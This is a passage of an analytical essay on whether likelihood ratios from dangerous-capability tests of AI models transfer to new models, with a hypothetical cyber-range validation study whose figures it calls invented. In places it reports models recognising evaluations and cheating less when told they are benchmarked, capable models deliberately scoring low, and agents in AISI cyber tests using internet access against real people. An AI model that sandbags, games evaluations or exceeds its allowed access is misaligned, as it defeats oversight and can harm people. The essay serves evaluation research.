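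The audit therefore gives mixed evidence about whether calibration carries over to new models. One predictor worked about equally well on most agents, but the exceptions were not obvious beforehand. The audit covered only ten agents, and the two large errors are based on a few hundred decisions at most. Cao also did not test whether a predictor trained on one benchmark stays calibrated on the other, which is what an evaluator would most like to know.

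### Ranking usually transfers better than calibration

Other studies changed the language, the subject or the model being judged. They used expected calibration error (unrelated to the ECE plot), which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Like Cao's measure, it applies to posterior probabilities, not LRs.

In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) used a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activations, to predict, before the model began to answer, whether it would solve a mathematics problem. They trained the probe on English problems and then applied it to translations into nine other languages. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) trained a probe to detect compliance in one of 20 domains and tested it in the others.

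In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on 32,419 answers from seven language models. This model reads a question and an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Its average AUC was 0.814 on 13 models that were not in the training data, compared with 0.862 on new answers from the original seven. One of the 13, GPT-6 Astra, was released after the training and had an AUC of 0.804. The researchers checked calibration on four of the 13, all with open weights.

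| Study | New setting | AUC, familiar | AUC, new | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paganelli and colleagues | Nine languages | 0.758 | 0.729 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* | Other domains | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.023 | 0.156 |
| Hayes and colleagues | Four open models | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.11–0.13 | 0.26 |

For the languages, "familiar" means that the probe was trained in the test language. In each study, the AUC fell by at most 0.05, while calibration error rose by a factor of two to seven.

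A change of domain can have a large effect on decisions even when the average false-alarm rate looks acceptable. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* set a threshold that gave 5% false alarms in one domain and applied it in another. The median false-alarm rate was 7%, but in the worst 5% of cases it was at least 26%. If the probe detects 90% of true cases (an invented figure), an alarm has an LR of 18 when the false-alarm rate is 5%, but only about 3.5 when it is 26%.

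Good ranking does not always transfer either. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained probes to detect lies. With the most data and full access to the model, the average AUC was 0.99 for the type of lie used in training and 0.67 for other types. Beyond a certain point, more training data improved results on familiar lies but worsened them on new ones, probably because the probes learned details of how the lies were produced, such as an instruction to lie in the system prompt. No conversion from score to LR could fix this, because the score is mostly missing the information that separates true cases from false ones.

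### How much is due to base rates?

Some of the calibration errors in the table would disappear if the systems reported LRs. In the study by Paganelli and colleagues, Qwen3-4B solved 72% of the problems in English and 15% in Swahili. If the probe found a sign of success with an LR of 2 in both languages, the correct probability would be 83% in English and 25% in Swahili. A probe that learned to output 83% would look badly calibrated in Swahili, even though its evidence was equally strong there.

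But base rates explain only some of the errors. Amram gave both hypotheses equal weight, so base rates could not have caused the errors in that study. Cao's two large errors remained after correction with the true success rates. Paganelli and colleagues recalibrated the English probes by fitting a single line to data from all ten languages. The calibration error fell only from 0.125 to 0.099, because the relation between score and success differed between languages.

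Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, show another way calibration can fail. They took a predictor of whether a model's answers were correct and calibrated it separately for each topic. For computer security questions where it gave a probability between 70% and 80%, the average prediction was 76.1%, close to the 74.7% of answers that were correct. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% for the rest. The average prediction was about 76% in both groups.

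The two errors cancel only while the mix of answers stays the same. If 80% of the answers on a new task came after the model had wavered between options, and accuracy in each group did not change, only 58% of these predictions would be right. Similarly, a score of 65% on a capability test might have an LR of 20 that is correct on average but too low for some types of model and too high for others. That LR would be wrong for a new generation of models in which one type had become more common.

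The remedy is to calibrate within each relevant group. Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on features of the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty. This reduced the mean squared error of the predictions by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks. Calibrating on the reasoning groups alone, without using the topics, also improved calibration within topics. Signs of uncertainty seem to mean much the same in nutrition as in computer security, so a conversion that uses them may transfer better. An evaluator still has to think of the right groups, and each additional group leaves less data for the others.

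### Repairing calibration with new labels

Recalibrating with a few labelled cases from the new setting can remove much of the calibration error. Hayes and colleagues did this for the four open models, using 100 graded answers from each, and the error fell from 0.21–0.30 to 0.05–0.08.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied language models used as judges, which estimate the probability that another model's answer is correct. They fitted a correction to these probabilities in one of eight domains, such as mathematics or summarisation, and applied it in another. They tested 1,176 such transfers, using 13 judges and answers from two models. A logistic correction from another domain made the predictions worse in 34% of the 448 main transfers. A simpler correction, fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new domain, made them worse in 9%.

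These two figures come from different methods as well as different data. The logistic correction has a slope and an offset, while the simpler one has only a slope. When both were fitted to 16 answers from the new domain, the rate of harm was 12% for the logistic correction and 9% for the slope-only one. When both were fitted to answers from another domain, the rates were 34% and 13%. Most of the harm therefore came from transferring the offset, probably because it reflects how often answers in the original domain were correct. Some of the harm also came from scarce data, since each fit in the original domain used only 24 answers.

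The transferred correction was still harmful in 55% of cases for four newer, better judges with seven to nine billion parameters. Their original probabilities were already better, so the correction had less to improve.

In Afrin and Shihab's tests, the difference in accuracy between the two domains, which is easy to measure, only weakly predicted such failures. Its correlation with the harm was 0.25 for answers from one model and 0.09 for the other. They also give an example of why it can mislead. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge gives half of the answers a 25% probability of being correct and the other half a 75% probability. In a new domain, the answers rated 25% are correct 75% of the time, and those rated 75% are correct only 25% of the time. Overall accuracy is 50% in both domains, but every prediction in the new one is off by 50 percentage points.

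No method can guarantee calibration in a new setting without labels or further assumptions. Suppose that every answer in a new domain looks the same to the judge, and that either 25% or 75% of them are correct. Without labels, an evaluator can't tell which, so any probability they choose will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases. Proving that a conversion has failed also takes many labels. Afrin and Shihab derived a test for errors of more than ten points. It detected none of the bad conversions with 256 labels per domain, and 13% of them with 1,024.

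In these studies, each label records whether one answer is correct, so a single new model can provide hundreds of labels. For a dangerous capability, the label is whether the model as a whole has it, so a new model provides only one label, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

An evaluator can at least choose varied reference data. When Hayes and colleagues trained their predictor on answers from four strong models, its average AUC on 11 new models was only 0.649. Adding three less capable models to the training data raised it to 0.814. Paganelli and colleagues trained a probe on ten languages instead of one, with the same total number of problems, and calibration error in the nine other languages fell from 0.125 to 0.043. But that probe had been trained on examples in every test language. Afrin and Shihab fitted the simpler correction to all domains except the new one. On average,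 this improved the predictions almost as much as using 16 labels from the new domain, but it made them worse in 17% of the transfers.

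## A validation study for a dangerous-capability likelihood ratio, worked through

Nobody appears to have published a Cllr or a Tippett plot for a dangerous-capability test, so this section works through a hypothetical study. The steps follow forensic practice, but the results are invented. The evidence on how hard each step would be is real, and much of it comes from tests of whether AI models can break into computer networks.

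### Fixing the two hypotheses

The evaluator first needs a threshold that sorts every reference model into H1 or H2. Developers' published thresholds are not precise enough for this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how three companies word their cyberattack thresholds. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it automates either whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. These are different skills, and a test result could have a very different LR for each.

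Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm depends on who can use the model, so testing the model alone cannot determine whether H1 or H2 is true. H1 could be true of a model if the developer released its weights, and H2 true of the same model if only vetted customers had access.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) collected thresholds from more companies and found that many rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios. One of the more concrete thresholds comes from the AI company Magic. It describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing, who has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. It specifies the attacker's skill, time and budget, but two evaluators could still disagree about what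 counts as a substantial chance.

In the constructed study, H1 is that the model takes control of a specified, hardened company network in at least half of its attempts, and H2 is that it succeeds in fewer than half. In each attempt, the model's safeguards are off, it has standard hacking tools and up to $500 of computing, and nobody is defending the network.

The budget has to be part of the hypothesis because it can change a model's label. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both solved it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median cost as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. On these figures, both models are H1-true with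 a limit of $500. With a limit of $200, only GPT-6.2 Astra would be, because more than half of GPT-6 Astra's runs cost more than that.

This is a general problem with such labels. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released over 18 months and found that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing budget and did not level off.

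### Where known truth could come from

For thresholds about helping people do harm, the most direct source is a human uplift trial. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. They divide the performance of people with the model by that of people without it to get an uplift ratio. (This is not an LR. A ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well, not that a result is five times as probable under H1.)

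Researchers can't ask participants to make a weapon, so they use a safer task that resembles the dangerous one. The label can depend on which task they choose. In one study described in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed a multistage procedure. An evaluator who used written protocols as the outcome could label a model H1-true, while one who used laboratory work might have no grounds to do so. A non-significant result doesn't justify an H2 label either. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which assess whether the effect is small enough to fall within preset limits.

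The choice of measure also matters, because the same odds ratio can correspond to different uplift ratios. If 10% of people could write the protocol unaided, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise that to 34% with the model, an uplift ratio of 3.4. If 50% could do it unaided, the figure would rise to 82%, a ratio of 1.6. Both ratios are below the threshold of "fivefold uplift" that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example.

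These trials can take months, and new models arrive much faster. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to past trials. This could help developers decide which models need a trial. But predicted uplift would make poor labels for validating a capability test, because the study would mostly measure whether one set of benchmarks agrees with another.

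An evaluator can test hacking ability on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks. Zero Energy is one of the most realistic ranges AISI has described. It took five months to build, the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

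Even so, Zero Energy has two flaws as a source of truth. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. Only the setup error could produce a wrong label for the constructed study's H1, since a model might succeed because of the extra access. The lack of defenders narrows the claim but doesn't make it false. Anterola and colleagues call range results the best public proxy for this kind of ability, but not a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

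Evaluators also have to reset a range between runs, because otherwise a model's label could depend on which model ran before it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model exploiting the progress another model had already made on a target.

A developer can also build reference models with a known capability, the positive controls that Kaur recommends. Models known to lack a capability are harder to find, because a model that does poorly on a test may still have the capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws in one benchmark. When other researchers gave it better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first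 attempt and 100% with several attempts.

Small or very old models would be safer choices for H2, but they are also easy cases. If every H2-true model in the study is far below the threshold, a high score will look like strong evidence of the capability, even though a new model just below the threshold might get the same score.

### What wrong labels do to the result

Suppose a test flags 80% of capable models and 5% of incapable ones, so the correct LR is 16 for a flag and about 1/4.8 for no flag. The table shows what an evaluator would measure with many models if some labels were randomly wrong.

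| Labels | LR of a flag | LR of no flag |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 16 | 1/4.8 |
| 10% of "incapable" models are capable | 6.4 | 1/4.4 |
| 10% of "capable" models are incapable | 14.5 | 1/3.5 |

Wrong H2 labels do the most damage to evidence for the capability, and Barnett and Thiergart's argument gives reason to doubt these labels. Wrong H2 labels also limit the LR the study can measure. If 10% of the models labelled incapable were actually capable, the measured LR could not exceed 10, even if the test never flagged a truly incapable model.

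Using uplift trials to label models would also limit the LR that a study could measure. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern and a 5% significance level. If half of the models were capable, and an evaluator labelled models with significant results H1 and the rest H2, about 5% of the labels in each group would be wrong. No test could then have a measured LR above 19.

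Random errors make the test look weaker than it is, but errors that the test and the labels share make it look stronger. If some capable models hold back on both the cyber range and the test, the evaluator will label them H2-true and count their low scores as correct results. In an earlier example, such models weakened the LR of a low score from 1/25 to about 1/4, but a study that took its labels from a range would still report 1/25. The labels should therefore come from a source that doesn't share the test's weaknesses, such as training that forces a model to show its ability, or evidence from real use.

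### Leaving out one family at a time

The constructed study has 20 model families, eight H1-true and 12 H2-true. A family is all the models a developer derives from one original training run, including smaller models trained to imitate them. Models in the same family tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, much as two recordings of one speaker sound alike, so the family is the independent unit.

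The evaluator gives one model from each family the same set of hacking tasks and groups the scores into three bands. Because there are so few families, the evaluator adds one to each count before calculating the shares, so that no LR is infinite. The LR for a high score is then (6/11)/(1/15), or 8.2.

| Score | H1-true families | H2-true families | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 0 | 8.2 |
| Middle | 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
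| Low | 1 | 9 | 0.27 |

The evaluator cross-validates these LRs, leaving out one family at a time. The resulting 20 LRs have a Cllr of 0.68. If the evaluator had fitted and tested the LRs on the same 20 families, Cllr would have been 0.57.

Now suppose the evaluator tests five versions from each family, all five always get the same score, and the evaluator leaves out one version at a time. The study seems to have 100 models, Cllr falls to 0.55, and the LR for a high score rises to 37.5, although the only new information is that versions within a family resemble each other. Treating each prompt as a separate unit would exaggerate the evidence even more.

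On the Tippett plot for the 20 families, the H1-true curve rises from one eighth at an LR of 0.15 to three eighths at 0.75 and to 1 at 7.5. The H2-true curve rises from right to left, reaching one quarter at an LR of 1.3 and 1 at 0.28. Reading both curves at LR = 1 gives misleading LRs for 38% of H1-true families and 25% of H2-true ones.

Leaving out each family when calculating its LR inflates those rates. A middle score has an LR of almost exactly 1, but leaving out an H1-true family with that score lowers it to 0.75, and leaving out an H2-true one raises it to 1.3. Every family in the middle band therefore gets a slightly misleading LR. The effect would disappear with hundreds of families, but in a study this small, an evaluator should check the size of the misleading LRs as well as their number.

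### How large a likelihood ratio the families support

None of the 12 H2-true families reached a high score. As with clean red-team trials, this sets only an upper limit on the rate of high scores among such families. The evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 22%, because 0.78^12 is about 5%. Even if every capable model scored high, the data would support an LR of at most 1/0.22, or about 4.5.

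The same data can give three figures. The simple rule in Klomp's thesis would cap the LR at 12, the number of H2-true cases. The estimate of 8.2 averages over all the rates that the evaluator considers possible, and 4.5 is the highest LR that the data can support with 95% confidence. A reader who wants a best estimate could reasonably use 8.2, but a regulator who asks what the developer has demonstrated should be told 4.5 or less.

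| LR to support | H2-true families needed, none with a high score |
|---|---|
| 4.5 | 12 |
| 10 | 29 |
| 20 | 59 |
| 100 | 299 |

These are minimum numbers, because they assume that every capable model scores high. Evidence that a capability is absent has a similar limit. If none of the eight H1-true families had scored low, the data would have supported an LR no lower than about 1/3.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years. At that pace, studying 299 systems would take almost 20 years, even if every one belonged to a new family that lacked the capability.

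Adding tasks to the test does not remove the limit. If none of the 12 families passes a set of 50 tasks, the 95% upper bound on the probability of passing the whole set is still 22%. Multiplying the LRs for separate tasks would give a larger LR, but it assumes that the tasks are independent, which a study of 12 families can't show. A family that does unexpectedly well on one hacking task will probably do well on others.

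### Leaving out one task at a time

A new model may also face a new task. To test this case, the evaluator leaves out one task, fits the LRs on the others and applies them to the one left out. As the simplest example, suppose there are two tasks, A and B, and so many families that the pass rates are known exactly.

| Task | Pass rate, H1 | Pass rate, H2 | LR of a pass | LR of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
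| A | 0.90 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.32 |
| Both pooled | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.25 |

An evaluator who pools the results will report an LR of 4 for a pass on either task. That LR is exactly calibrated over equal numbers of each task, because passes are four times as common under H1 as under H2, but it is wrong for each task separately. A reader who starts with a 10% probability of H1 would move to 31% after any pass, when the correct figure is 22% for a pass on task A and 61% for a pass on task B.

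Cllr barely reflects the problem. The next table compares LRs fitted on the same task, on both tasks together, and on the other task alone.

| LRs fitted on | Cllr on task A | Cllr on task B |
|---|---|---|
| The same task | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Both tasks pooled | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| The other task | 0.96 | 0.75 |

Pooling raises Cllr by only about 0.02 on task A and 0.04 on task B, too little to detect with 20 families. The difference is much clearer when a task is left out. The LRs from task B are almost useless on task A, where Cllr rises to 0.96. The Tippett plot shows why. On task A, 35% of H2-true families would get an LR of 14, while a calibrated system would give an LR that high to at most 7%. When the LRs from task A are applied to task B, 30% of H1-true families would fail the task and get an LR of 0.15, about twice the share that calibration allows.

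Real tasks differ in this way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives two models' success rates on easy, medium and hard challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not solve Zero Energy, succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra, which could solve it, succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. If these two models were typical of H2 and H1, a success would have an LR of 4.5 on an easy challenge, 2 on a medium one and 2.3 on a hard one. Two models are far too few to estimate an LR, but the figures suggest that an evaluator can't assume harder tasks give stronger evidence.

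The evaluator should use separate LRs for each type of task where there are enough families. For a new task, the result from leaving tasks out is more realistic. The strictest version leaves out a family and a task together, since a developer testing a new model on a new range has no earlier data on either.

### When models suspect a test

Everything so far assumes that a new model with the capability would behave in the test like the capable reference models, but it might not if it recognises the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report.

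A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't by itself make an LR wrong. If the reference models had the same suspicions and reacted in the same way, their scores would already include the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness of being tested from invariance, which means behaving the same whether or not the model believes it is in a test. It criticises Anthropic for measuring how often Mythos 5.2 was aware without estimating how much this changed its behaviour, or in which direction. An evaluator would need both the size and the direction of the change to correct an LR.

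The direction of the gap between behavior in tests and in real use isn't obvious. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models made the right choice less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them if it was wrong.

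The size of the effect can also change suddenly between model versions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and, by its own account, very tentative experiment that added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line hints at what the benchmark measures, which may be why it worked when a plain statement about an evaluation did not in the OpenAI study.

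An evaluator who calibrated on the older model could report strong evidence of honesty when there was hardly any. Let H1 be that a model is prone to cheating, and H2 that it never cheats. With the added line, a clean run has an LR of 0.47 if models under H1 behave like Fable 5.1, and 0.93 if they behave like Fable 5.2. After five independent clean runs, the combined LR would be about 1/44 in the first case and 0.70 in the second.

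These studies concern safety behaviour, and what leads a model to hide a skill may differ from what leads it to hide unsafe behaviour. But the same experiment would work for capability tests. The evaluator could run each reference model and the new model with and without a statement of the test's purpose, and compare the changes in score. If the new model's score changed much more than theirs, the reference models would be a poor guide to it.

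### When abilities outrun the reference models

The reference models can also be too weak. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two models had solved Zero Energy. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

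This kind of progress makes both the numerator and the denominator of the LR unreliable. The numerator is the probability of the score if H1 is true. Before the Astra models, AISI had no model for which H1 was known to be true at a threshold like Zero Energy, so an evaluator could not have measured how such models score on other tests. Developers most need to catch the first model to cross a threshold, but they have no positive examples for it.

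The denominator changes because H2-true models improve too. Suppose no H2-true family could pass an easy hacking test when the evaluator calibrated it. A year later, half of the models still below the threshold can pass it, and so can 90% of those above. The LR of a pass is now 1.8, but an evaluator using the old table would still report 8.2. If the threshold stays fixed while models improve, old data will tend to overstate the evidence from a pass and understate the evidence from a failure.

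Test conditions change as well. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents used their internet access to act against real people. Before resuming, it tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. The tighter controls and the monitoring could both affect scores, so older models' results from before these changes may not be suitable calibration data. The evaluator would have to run those models again, if they were still available.

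### Caps, recalibration and narrower claims

The easiest response to these problems is to cap the LRs. In the constructed study, the limits would be about 4.5 and 1/3. A reader who started at 10% would end up between about 3% and 33%, whatever the new model's score. A cap limits the damage from a misleading result but doesn't correct it. A capable model that deliberately scored low would still get an LR of about 1/3, when the correct value might be above 1.

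Recalibrating for each new model would address the cause more directly. The evaluator doesn't know the new model's label, but the developer could make two copies with known labels, training one intensively on hacking until it was capable and restricting the other's computing budget until it could no longer complete the range. Both would share the new model's tendencies, including how it responds to being tested. Comparing their scores would show how the score changes with ability in this particular model. But the copies would count as one family, so they could not raise the limit of 4.5. Because its training resembled the test, the trained copy might also score higher than a model that had acquired the same ability in the ordinary way.

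The evaluator can avoid much of this by making a narrower claim. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs. If the runs were independent, its success rate on that network, under those conditions, is above 78% with 95% confidence. The evaluator needs no reference families for this claim, having observed the ability directly. The claim doesn't cover networks with active defenders or the public version of the model, whose safeguards are on. AISI states the second limitation explicitly.

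Failure is much weaker evidence, even for a narrow claim. If a model failed all 12 attempts, the same calculation puts its success rate below 22%, but only with the tools, instructions and budget that the evaluator used, and only if the model was trying to succeed.

Someone still has to connect the narrow result to the harm. Jackson and colleagues propose making this connection with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which each link has a probability. One link could run from success on a range to success against a defended company, and another from there to the number of attacks. A validated LR could supply the evidence for the first step, but experts would have to estimate many of the later ones until better data existed. Anterola and colleagues tried a similar calculation of expected harm for biological weapons and found the evidence too limited to support a number.
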